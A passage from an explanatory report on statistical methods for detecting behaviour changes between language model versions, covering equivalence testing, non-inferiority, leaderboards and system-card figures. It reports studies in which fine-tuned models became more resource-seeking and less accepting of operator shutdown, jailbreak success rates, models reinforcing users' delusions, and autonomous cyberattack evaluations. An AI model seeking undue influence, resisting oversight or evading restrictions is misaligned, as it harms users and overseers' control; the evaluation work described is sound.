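Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, avoid this by splitting the prompts in two. They group prompts by topic and collect answers from both models. For each topic, GPT-5 reads about 20 pairs of answers from one part and describes how the models differ. A cheaper model then receives this description and single answers from the other part. It is not told which model wrote each answer, and it scores how well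 the answer fits the description of the original model. If the scores separate the two models better than chance, the description passes. The researchers apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% across all descriptions for each set of prompts.

They first tested the method on planted changes, by instructing one copy of a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas. In all four runs for each persona, at least one description identified it, according to an AI judge. On average, 65% of the topics revealed it. They then examined three real modifications of Llama models, using three collections of prompts:

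| Modification | Persona statements (135 descriptions) | Wikipedia sentence openings (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 passed | 25 passed | 13 passed |
| Editing ten facts | 41 passed | 37 passed | 13 passed |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 passed | 10 passed | 0.7 passed |

These are averages over three runs. The fact editing had the most surprising effects. One edited fact was about Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the edited model often drifted into politics in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. The usual yes-or-no version of the persona test had shown almost no change. The Harry Potter model was slightly more likely to leave sentences unfinished or complete them wrongly. Using the descriptions that passed to rank a random pair of answers, one from each model, gave the correct order only 59% of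 the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The zero in the table is encouraging because the researchers used 400 test answers per description for that model, more than for the other two. The counts for the misconception questions may be too high. That collection has only 817 questions, so the researchers sampled each one many times, but their test treats the answers as independent. A developer could measure the method's false-alarm rate with a null test that compares two independent samples from the same version.

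A description that passes helps tell the models apart, but parts of it may be false. Pope and colleagues also warn that the method may miss rare failures, because it is based on typical answers. Testing more descriptions also makes each difference harder to confirm. They calculate that one description needs 92 test answers to give 80% power to detect a difference that lets the scorer rank 65% of pairs correctly. With a Bonferroni-style limit for 135 descriptions, each needs 264.

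### Screening first and confirming afterwards

Strict correction is hard to defend when the purpose is to catch harm. In the example with 200 behaviours, a Bonferroni correction with 603 prompts per behaviour would miss eight of the ten real rises. The developer would ship all eight to avoid a few false alarms that more testing could have ruled out.

She can instead screen with an uncorrected 5% threshold and then retest the alarms on new prompts. The screen gives about 18 alarms, 8 of them real. She then runs both versions on about 1,400 new prompts for each of the 18 behaviours and applies a Bonferroni correction for those 18 tests only. Each of these tests has 90% power to detect a 3-point rise, so she will confirm about 7 of the 10 real changes. The probability that she confirms one or more false alarms is at most 5%.

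The second stage increases the total number of prompts by 21%. With the same total, a single round with Bonferroni would find only about 3 of the 10 real changes. For serious harms, she could screen at 20% instead, which would flag about 47 behaviours and confirm 8 of the 10 real changes with 62% more prompts. A single round with Bonferroni would need 158% more prompts to find as many.

The second stage needs new prompts, because behaviours were flagged on the old ones partly by luck. She could combine the evidence from both stages, but she would then have to correct for all 200 behaviours again, since the first stage tested all of them. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* shows that methods for combining evidence in multi-stage studies are formally equivalent to anytime-valid tests.

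She could also divide the 5% unequally. Suppose she reserves half of it for the five most dangerous behaviours, so that each has a limit of 0.005. With 603 prompts, her power for those five rises from 20% to 50%, while her power for the other 195 falls to about 15%.

Even at 90% power, the confirmation test will miss one in ten real 3-point rises. If the behaviour is dangerous, failing to confirm an alarm is not enough reason to treat the new version as safe.

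## When does finding no difference show that nothing changed?

The developer rewrites the rule again and compares the next version with the old one on 400 new, unrelated prompts. The old version fails on 24 and the new one on 26. Only the new version fails on 11 of the prompts, and only the old one fails on 9. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.82, but that alone does not show that the behaviour has stayed the same.

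### Why a non-significant result can be weak evidence

A test may find no difference because there is none, or because it used too few prompts to detect one. To judge how much this result should reassure her, she can compare how often she would get it if there were no difference with how often she would get it if there were one. The table assumes that 7% of prompts are discordant, as in her first comparison.

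| Unrelated prompts | Not significant if nothing changed | Not significant if the rate rose by 3 points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 79% | 1.2 |
| 400 | 95% | 37% | 2.5 |
| 603 | 95% | 20% | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 19 |

With 100 prompts, she would usually get a non-significant result whether there was a 3-point rise or no change. If she had thought the two equally likely beforehand, that result would lower the probability of a rise only from 50% to 45%.

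Medical researchers have often mistaken a failure to find a difference for evidence that there is none. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation had shown that 1,800 patients were needed, but the trial had 100, which gave it a 5% chance of detecting a worthwhile difference. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate. The paper also describes 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only 5 found a significant effect, but the 24 trials together showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%.

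### Testing for equivalence

No test can show that a change is exactly zero, but a test can show that it is small. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing a margin *m*, the smallest change that would matter, and trying to reject every change at least that large. The procedure consists of two one-sided tests. If *d* is the observed difference, the developer calculates

*z*<sub>upper</sub> = (*m* − *d*) / SE and *z*<sub>lower</sub> = (*m* + *d*) / SE

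The first statistic tests whether the true change could be a rise of *m* or more, and the second tests whether it could be a fall of *m* or more. If both exceed 1.645, the 5% threshold for a one-sided test, the analyst declares the versions equivalent within the margin *m*.

In the example, 5% of the prompts are discordant, so the standard error is 1.12 points. With a margin of 3 points, the z-scores are 2.5 / 1.12 = 2.24 and 3.5 / 1.12 = 3.13, so the versions pass. With a margin of 2 points, the first z-score is 1.34, so they fail.

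Equivalently, she can check whether the 90% confidence interval, here −1.3 to +2.3 points, lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests leaves out 5% at one end. She doesn't need to correct for running two tests, since both have to pass and the true change can't be too large in both directions at once.

The data therefore rule out a large rise, such as one from 6% to 9%, but not a rise of 2.3 points, which is more than a third of the 6% baseline. If she had used ten paraphrases of each of 40 scenarios, with the earlier design effect of 1.9, the interval would run from −2.0 to just over +3.0 points, and the versions would narrowly fail even with the wider margin.

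A difference can be significant, equivalent, both or neither:

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion with a 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 failures against 26 | +0.5 | −1.7 to 2.7 | −1.3 to 2.3 | No change as large as 3 points |
| 24 against 36, unrelated prompts | +3.0 | 0.4 to 5.6 | 0.8 to 5.2 | A rise, possibly a serious one |
| 24 against 36, paraphrased prompts | +3.0 | −0.5 to 6.5 | 0.0 to 6.0 | Inconclusive |
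| Accuracy of the small Llama model with an 8-bit cache | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.4 | −1.1 to −0.5 | A real loss, but a small one |

*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter in Lakens's online textbook, recommends always stating the margin and not describing equivalent results as "no effect", because changes smaller than the margin remain possible. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on puzzles in English and Korean, shows why the margin matters. McNemar's test found a significant gap between the languages for four models, but all 12 models tested for equivalence passed with a margin of 10 points. That margin may suit puzzle scores, but a developer using it could call a version equivalent when its rate of rule-breaking had risen from 6% to 12%.

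### Choosing the margin

The developer has to set the margin before seeing the data. Otherwise she can see an interval that ends at 2.3 points and choose a margin of 2.5 to fit it. In its 2005 guideline on drug trials, the European Medicines Agency required both clinical and statistical reasons for a margin and said that no single rule could cover every case.

In a safety test, the margin should be based on the harm that a change would do, but researchers often justify their margins in other ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to test whether eight models were equivalent, because the gap between those models and another group was 30 to 48 points. Five points is small compared with that gap, but the comparison doesn't show how many users a 5-point change would affect.

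A margin in percentage points also becomes less strict as the behaviour becomes rarer. A rise of 3 points is half of a 6% baseline but 30 times a 0.1% baseline. Regulators sometimes limit the ratio of two risks instead. From 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration asked makers of new type 2 diabetes drugs to show that the 95% interval for the relative risk of heart attacks and similar events stayed below 1.8. The FDA dropped this uniform requirement from a later draft of its guidance.

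The number of prompts limits how small a margin a researcher can test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of a law school admission test, used a 2-point margin on 1,037 questions but not on an official test with only 77.

Some researchers avoid choosing a margin by reporting the tightest one that their data support, called the equivalence bound. It is the end of the 90% interval that lies further from zero:

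equivalence bound = |*d*| + 1.645 × SE

The bound for the developer's new comparison is 2.3 points. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports such a bound because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant. Readers can judge the bound by their own standards, but the developer still has to decide whether 2.3 points is acceptable before she releases the model.

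### Showing that a version is no worse

A fall in rule-breaking is no reason to delay a release, so the developer can drop the lower test and use only the upper one. This is called a non-inferiority test. The new version passes if the upper end of the 90% interval is below the margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) calls the corresponding aim for drugs "non-inferior safety". It uses 95% intervals, which allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing a drug exactly at the margin. With a 95% interval, the developer's upper limit is 2.7 points, still below the margin of 3.

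A non-inferiority test is very different from releasing a version because a test found no significant harm. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, give an example in which the new model's true score is 0.20 lower than the old model's, the largest acceptable loss is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that releases the new model unless its loss is significantly larger than 0.05 would release it 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a non-inferiority test.

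They also simulated a release with 32 separate categories of task, 512 examples in each and a permitted loss of 2 points per category. One category had a true loss of 2.2 points. The rule based on detecting harm released the model in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. A violation this small is almost impossible to detect with 512 examples, so 99.7% is close to a worst case. But the rule got weaker as the number of categories grew, because its Bonferroni correction made harm harder to declare and the model therefore easier to release.

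Testing many behaviours for non-inferiority needs no such correction if the new version has to pass every test. If one behaviour is worse by more than its margin, the developer can release the version by mistake only if that behaviour's test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, passing every test takes more prompts. If 5.5% of prompts are discordant, as in the old version's two runs, an unchanged version needs about 380 prompts for an 80% chance of passing one test with a 3-point margin. For the same chance of passing 200 independent tests, it needs about 1,350 prompts per test. With a 1-point margin, it needs about 3,400 prompts for the same chance of passing even one test.

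Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with real data when they trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits. They required each new network to be no more than 3 points worse on any digit. With only 35 to 37 test examples per digit and a very conservative statistical test, every candidate failed, including some that were slightly more accurate overall than the original.

If a team tries many candidates on the same prompts and releases any that passes such a test, the 5% limit no longer holds. In a simulation with 100 candidates, all slightly too harmful, this procedure led to a release 97.5% of the time. Small permitted losses also add up over successive releases, which is another reason to compare every candidate with a fixed old version.

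### Checking that the test can find a change

In an ordinary comparison, a poor test hides real changes but doesn't create false ones. In an equivalence or non-inferiority test, hiding a real change can produce the result the developer hopes for. If the prompts are too easy, neither version fails and the two look identical. An AI judge that misses failures also shrinks the measured difference between versions, so the margin must be reduced by the same factor. The European Medicines Agency calls a trial's ability to detect differences "assay sensitivity" and warns that without it a finding of equivalence may be impossible to interpret. Its preferred check is to give a third group of patients a placebo, since a sensitive trial should show that the established drug works better than the placebo.

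For a language model, the equivalent is a version the developer has deliberately made worse. She could delete the rule from the system prompt and confirm that the failure rate rises. She can also run a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same version and should find no difference. She has already done this with the old version, which failed 24 times in each of its two runs.

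Kaplan, a lecturer at Stanford, used both checks in an October 2026 study of how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. He tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason at length before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not. His prompts covered three behaviours:

- declining opportunities to gain more resources or influence than a task needs (30 scenarios with six paraphrases each);
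- accepting that an operator may stop or modify the model (another 30 scenarios with six paraphrases each);
- refusing clearly harmful requests (35 requests, without paraphrases).

An AI judge labelled each answer acceptable or not, and Kaplan resampled whole scenarios to calculate the intervals.

Every version answered every prompt twice, so he could compare each version with itself. This gave him 40 null tests for each behaviour. The 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 of the 40 tests for resource-seeking, 1 of 40 for accepting oversight and none of 40 for harmful requests. At a 5% false alarm rate, he would expect about 2 in each set, so the tests gave no sign that his intervals were too narrow. However, they don't cover data noise, because every prompt has a true difference of zero when a version is compared with itself. They also can't reveal an error that affects one version more than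 another.

He also measured where the noise in his comparisons came from. The judge accounted for 2 to 16% of the variance, and randomness in the models' answers accounted for 73 to 96%. The rest, at most 25%, came from real differences that varied from question to question. A more consistent judge would therefore have improved precision only a little, but more scenarios would have helped.

The smallest change a comparison could detect with 80% power depended strongly on the model and the behaviour. The table lists this minimum, in percentage points, for comparisons that found little or no change.

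| | Resource-seeking | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5 to 3.2 | 5.2 to 5.7 | 11.1 to 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5 to 8.0 | 8.6 to 8.7 | 21.7 to 23.3 |
| Llama | 8.3 to 10.8 | 7.6 to 11.3 | 19.6 to 20.5 |

With reasoning on, Qwen gave an acceptable answer to about 95% of the resource-seeking prompts, so its answers varied little and small changes were easy to detect. The 35 harmful requests were too few to detect anything but a very large change.

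### A precise result that held for only one setting

Kaplan produced changes of known strength by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of answers that contained subtly harmful advice. He compared each fine-tuned model with a version fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions, which separates the effect of the harmful advice from that of fine-tuning. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers to the resource-seeking prompts, in percentage points.

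| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed almost unaffected by training data that was three-quarters harmful. Its share of acceptable answers changed by −1.2 points, with a 90% interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so the equivalence bound was 2.9 points. A second training run with another seed gave a bound of 4.3 points. A developer with a 5-point margin would have passed both versions. But when Kaplan switched off reasoning in the first version, without changing its weights, its share of acceptable answers was 30.4 points lower than the comparison version's.

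The medical advice changed in the same way. On new medical questions, the version trained on 75% harmful answers gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off. With reasoning off, its internal activations had also moved about 71% of the way towards those of the fully harmful version on a measure of power-seeking.

Even a little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment on the same version, the drop was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points with at most 256 tokens of it. Kaplan suggests that the training data, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning lets its original safety training take effect again. He didn't test which is right. Reasoning also raised the share of acceptable answers in every version, which left less room for differences near the top of the scale, but that can't account for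 a gap of 30 points.

An equivalence bound applies only to the configuration tested. Shortening or disabling a model's reasoning to save money creates a different version, so a developer who lets customers do this needs to test both settings.

How a test handles unfinished answers can also hide a change. When Qwen used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. In the experiment with limited reasoning, he instead cut the model off after 4,096 tokens and made it answer. The drop at 75% harmful data was then 4.4 points, and its 95% interval excluded zero.

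Some of his other null results are much weaker. With reasoning off and 25% harmful data, the 4.7-point drop was not significant, but the equivalence bound was 9.2 points. Larger shares of harmful data produced steadily larger drops, so the change was probably real and 30 scenarios were too few to confirm it.

The study is a single-author preprint on two small models, and Kaplan made the changes deliberately rather than observing ordinary updates. Most training conditions had only one run. He calculated the equivalence bounds after the experiments. He had used 5 points as "no effect" when planning them but had not fixed it as the margin. Results from the same unmodified model also differed by up to about 3 points between servers, and the comparison at 75% with reasoning on used different servers for the two versions. A server difference of that size could raise that comparison's bound from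 2.9 points to nearly 6, but it could not explain a drop of 30 points. The comparisons with reasoning off did not mix servers.

### Should a missed change count for more than a false alarm?

An ordinary test at the 5% level limits false alarms and leaves the rate of missed changes to the sample size. For a safety test, the developer may prefer the opposite. A simple calculation shows how much the threshold should move. Suppose that either nothing has changed or the failure rate has risen by 3 points, and that she gives the rise a probability *q* beforehand. If missing it costs *C*<sub>miss</sub> and a false alarm costs *C*<sub>alarm</sub>, the expected cost is lowest when she stops the release at a z-score above

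*t* = *k*/2 + ln( (1 − *q*) *C*<sub>alarm</sub> / (*q* *C*<sub>miss</sub>) ) / *k*

where *k* is the rise divided by the standard error. With 400 unrelated prompts and the standard error of 1.31 points from her first comparison, *k* is 2.29. If *q* is 10%, the best thresholds are:

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Stop the release if the rate rises by | False alarms | Missed rises |
|---|---|---|---|
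| Equal | 2.8 points | 2% | 43% |
| 10 times | 1.4 points | 14% | 12% |
| 100 times | 0.1 points | 46% | 1% |

Under these assumptions, the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors is best only if a miss is about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio seems far too low for a behaviour that could injure someone. But the last row shows that, with this many prompts, moving the threshold far enough to avoid nearly all misses would also stop almost half of the harmless releases.

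More prompts reduce both errors. Kaplan notes that a monitor should have higher power when misses do more harm than false alarms. Raising power from 80% to 90% takes about 1.3 times as many independent scenarios.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that the new version is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. With a 5% error rate, a version that is worse by more than the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing. Too little data therefore delays releases instead of letting harmful versions through. Suppose the margin is 3 points and the two versions' results differ on 5.5% of prompts. An unchanged version would then pass 82% of the time with 400 unrelated prompts, but only 36% of the time with 100. This gives a team that wants to release quickly a reason to test more, whereas testing less makes a release easier under a rule that blocks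 only versions shown to be significantly worse.

Altman and Bland think it is usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, and they question whether a lack of evidence justifies inaction when public health is at stake. Both points favour the stricter test for serious harms. The main argument against using it for every behaviour is that keeping the old version has drawbacks too. The update may fix a dangerous fault, and a team that must prove 200 behaviours unchanged may never release it. The developer could require non-inferiority for the few behaviours that could cause serious harm and screen the rest for significant rises, with a threshold based on how much harm a missed rise would do.

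## How often are reported differences between versions noise?

No survey seems to have repeated a large set of published comparisons between model versions and counted how many hold up. Such a survey would be difficult, because companies withdraw old versions and rarely publish results for individual prompts. Published p-values can't show how many reported differences are noise, because nobody knows how many of the tested changes are real.

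The existing evidence covers three kinds of comparison: public leaderboard rankings, outsiders' tests of models that changed while in use, and the reports developers publish with new versions.

### Gaps on leaderboards

Kotawala examined two public leaderboards of open models. He counted the pairs of models that were "unresolved", meaning the test had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. On the first leaderboard, he compared five small models on four tests, which gives 40 pairs.

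| Gap in accuracy | Pairs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

In total, 11 of the 40 pairs were unresolved, or 14 with a Bonferroni correction. On the second leaderboard, the ten models with the highest scores on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro form nine pairs of neighbors in the ranking, and four of those pairs were unresolved.

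Models in an unresolved pair can still differ in accuracy, because Kotawala's standard is much stricter than the usual threshold of 0.05. For example, the eighth and ninth models on MMLU-Pro differ by 0.86 points. His formula requires about 13,000 questions for a gap of that size, slightly more than the test has, so the pair counts as unresolved. Yet those figures imply a p-value of 0.007, which most researchers would call significant. Only three of the nine gaps have a p-value above 0.05, and even in those pairs the true accuracies probably differ a little, though the test can't show which model is ahead.

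Treating the questions in each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as a cluster raises the number of unresolved pairs from four to six. The table shows how many questions it would take to resolve four of the pairs.

| Ranks compared | Gap | Questions needed if unrelated | Questions needed with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 points | 34,000 | 41,000 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 points | 430 | 13,600 |
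| 5 and 6 | 1.88 points | 5,800 | 39,000 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 points | 13,000 | 24,600 |

The fourth model has a wide lead over the fifth, but most of it comes from a few subjects, which gives a design effect of 31.5. The lead could be much smaller with different subjects. Someone who cares only about these 14 subjects can use the lower count of four.

Neither leaderboard shows how often a difference between two versions of the same model is noise, because most of the pairs are models from different developers. The counts also depend heavily on which pairs Kotawala chose, since a ranking places models with similar scores next to each other. Successive versions of one model may have even closer scores, but they also tend to fail on the same questions, which reduces the noise in a paired comparison.

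As Kotawala notes, Card and colleagues had already argued in 2020 that comparisons in language research were routinely underpowered.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Outsiders have also tested commercial models before and after an update. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models, on eight tasks. Some of the changes were far too large to be due to chance. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 1,506 opinion survey questions in March and 22.1% in June.

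GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all of the opinion survey questions in June, but 27% of its answers had changed since March. Chen and colleagues ran each version twice to measure how much of this was random. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so randomness could explain at most about a quarter of the changes. Kaplan calls these rates the closest published counterpart to his own null test.

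Other results are less certain. Chen and colleagues wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly. GPT-3.5 answered 2 of them in March and 8 in June. As in the running example, the totals alone don't give a paired p-value, but they limit its range. If the June version answered both of the questions that the March version had answered, all 6 discordant questions are in the same direction and the p-value is 0.03. If it answered neither, the discordant questions split 8 to 2 and the p-value is 0.11.

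The table gives these limits for several of the results. A jailbreak is text that tries to get a model to ignore its restrictions.

| Behaviour | Questions | March | June | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers a sensitive question | 100 | 21 | 5 | below 0.003 |
| GPT-3.5 answers a sensitive question | 100 | 2 | 8 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5 answers one with a jailbreak added | 100 | 100 | 96 | 0.13 |
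| GPT-4 writes code that runs as delivered | 50 | 26 | 5 | below 0.0002 |
| GPT-4 writes code that works after removal of any extra text | 50 | 26 | 35 | 0.004 to 0.20 |

GPT-4 became more reluctant to answer sensitive questions, but the evidence that GPT-3.5 became less reluctant is weak. Chen and colleagues published their prompts and the models' answers, so anyone can compute the exact paired result.

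The results in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* can't show how often updates change behaviour, because the tasks weren't meant to be a representative sample. The paper's stated goal was to demonstrate that substantial drift exists on simple tasks. It also cites an earlier project, ChatLog, which followed ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found mostly shifts below 5%.

### A real change that was not a loss of ability

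In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and GPT-4 did far worse in June than in March. This result attracted the most attention, and many readers took it as proof that GPT-4 was deteriorating.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always called a number prime, while the June version almost always called it composite. In their view, neither version was checking. The update had changed which answer the model guessed, and its accuracy collapsed because the original test contained only primes.

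They distinguish a model's capabilities, which come mostly from its long and expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which developers adjust regularly with cheaper fine-tuning. A behaviour can change a lot while the capability stays the same. No significance test would have caught the misreading, because the difference between the two versions was real and testing more primes would only have made the p-value smaller.

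Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This may not contradict the critique, because the two teams used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that no shortcut would work. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. A model that labeled numbers composite if they were even or ended in 5, and prime otherwise, would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as the March version. A score of 84% is therefore weak evidence that a model can test for primes, though this doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the shortcut.

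The update also had a clearer effect on the same task. The prompt told the model to think step by step. In March, GPT-4 wrote out its steps, which raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, it usually gave only an answer, and the instruction made almost no difference to its accuracy.

The code results are similar. Far fewer of GPT-4's programs ran without editing in June, largely because the model had begun to put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version had more working programs than the earlier one, 35 compared with 26, although that difference may be chance. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the formatting change would still have been a serious problem for a company that fed GPT-4's output straight into other software.

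### One model name, two months apart

An outsider may not know that a model has changed. OpenAI offers developers a ChatGPT-5 model under the name "gpt-5-chat-latest" and can switch that name to an updated version without notice. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested the model in October 2025 and compared the results with those of an earlier benchmark run in August.

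Both tests used the same 14 opening messages, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. Another language model played the user for 20 turns, and GPT-5 graded each reply for harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as pushing back. Harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by roughly ten to one in August, and the ratio was roughly reversed in October.

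Replies in the same conversation are related, so each test has 14 independent units rather than 280. Even so, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.013 if 12 of the 14 conversations had moved in the same direction, and a reversal this large makes that likely. The more serious concern is that something other than the model may have changed between August and October, such as the behaviour of the simulated user. Kirgis and colleagues also compared August and October results for an older model, ChatGPT-4o, and found them roughly the same. Such a change would probably have affected both models' results.

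A benchmark score needs a date as well as a model name, because the deployed model can differ from the tested one. Kirgis and colleagues conclude from this that work on safety benchmarks is "practically for naught." That goes too far, since one of the two models they checked had not noticeably changed.

The gap they measured between ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 also depended on how they accessed the models. In the ordinary chat interface, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5. Through the API, the connection that software developers use, ChatGPT-4o behaved worse and ChatGPT-5 behaved better, so the gap was wider. Testing only through the API would have overestimated the improvement for ordinary users.

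Google's models have shown large shifts too. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured how often three successive versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade a user of something harmful. In two of the worst categories, physical violence and the sexual assault of minors, the rate was about 50 percentage points lower in the latest version than in the earlier ones. A drop that large would be statistically significant with as few as 12 topics if none moved the other way. The paper credits part of the improvement to its own research, but comparing scores cannot establish why Google's model changed.

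Kaplan lists five studies of behaviour in deployed models, including those by Chen and Kirgis and their colleagues, and notes that none gives the smallest change it could have detected. This omission matters a great deal for the small changes and null results in such studies, though hardly at all for a reversal or a 50-point fall.

### Three successes against six

Expensive tests often produce very small counts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that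 a newer checkpoint of the same model completed it in 6 of 10.

The older checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, so the success rate appears to have doubled. Fisher's exact test applies here because the attempts do not come in matched pairs, which McNemar's test requires. It treats the total of 9 successes in 20 attempts as fixed. If the two checkpoints were equally good, those successes would be divided between them at random. The newer checkpoint would get 6 or more of them 18.5% of the time and 3 or fewer equally often, so the two-sided p-value is 0.37.

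That is no evidence that the checkpoints are equal. If their true success rates were 30% and 60%, a test with ten attempts per checkpoint would detect the difference only about 12% of the time. AISI would need 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint for 80% power, and each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

The newer checkpoint also completed a second AISI simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never did. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, an exact test that combines both simulations gives a p-value of 0.07. This suggests that the newer checkpoint is better, but falls just short of the usual threshold of 0.05. AISI has only these two simulations of this kind, so it did not pick the favourable ones from a longer list.

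The number of steps completed could add information, because counting only successes treats an attempt that fails at step 31 the same as one that fails at step 5. The earlier checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Three attempts completed all 32, so the other seven averaged about 18, which puts the standard deviation between attempts at nearly 7 steps or more. With that much variation, the newer checkpoint would have to average about 28 steps for the difference to be significant. AISI shows the newer checkpoint's average in a chart, but a proper test would need the result of each attempt.

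How much this uncertainty matters depends on the claim. AISI wants to know what the most capable models can do, and three completions of Cooling Tower are enough to prove that the newer checkpoint can complete it. The results don't show that the earlier checkpoint couldn't, because with a true success rate of 15% it would still fail ten times in a row about 20% of the time. AISI's broader conclusion, that a later checkpoint of the same model can change its estimate of what frontier systems can do, is sound, but the results wouldn't support a claim that the success rate on The Last Ones had doubled.

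### What developers report

Developers usually publish their own comparisons in a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, compares two new models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, with several versions of their predecessor. OpenAI reports values for the latest versions of its earlier models and warns against comparing the new scores with those in older cards, because its graders and test sets change. For many of the differences, it also says whether they are statistically significant.

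But the safety tables give pass rates without prompt counts or confidence intervals, and OpenAI does not name the test it used or say whether it compared the versions prompt by prompt. Readers therefore cannot check the claims directly.

Readers can sometimes work out an unreported number of prompts from the pass rates. On prompts about extremism, the six models in the table have pass rates of 0.943, 0.925 or 0.906. If every answer was a pass or a fail, the smallest number of prompts that fits these rates is 53, with 50, 49 and 48 passes, though a multiple such as 106 would also fit. With 53 prompts, the June version of the old model failed 3 times and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5 times. Depending on how many failures they share, the exact paired p-value is between 0.5 and 0.73, so OpenAI is right that the difference is not significant.

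The 53 prompts are too few to show that the two versions "perform comparably", as OpenAI puts it. With that sample, the exact test could give a p-value below 0.05 only if the new model failed at least 9 times, three times as often as the old one. The upper end of the 90% interval used in equivalence testing is a rise of at least 8 percentage points, and perhaps more than 12, from a failure rate below 6%.

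OpenAI also reports no statistically significant differences from the earlier models on tests for users under 18, which is hard to reconcile with its own table. The pass rate on prompts about eating disorders rose from 0.635 for the June version to 0.808 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same row also contains rates of 0.637 and 0.810, each only 0.002 higher than one of those. Pass-or-fail rates can differ by so little only if there are more than 330 scored answers. With that many unrelated answers, a 17-point rise would be at least five standard errors. Perhaps OpenAI meant only that no rate fell significantly. Otherwise, many of the answers must come from the same prompts or from closely related ones, with a design effect of nearly 7. The prompt counts would show which explanation is right.

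The number of comparisons matters too. The card's safety tables cover 21 categories for each of the two new models. That makes 42 comparisons with the old version, so a 5% threshold would produce about two false alarms even if nothing had changed. OpenAI mentions no correction for this. It names four clear exceptions to its general finding of no difference:

- GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on gore.
- It also did worse on sexual content.
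- In long simulated conversations about self-harm, its share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% to 90.1%.
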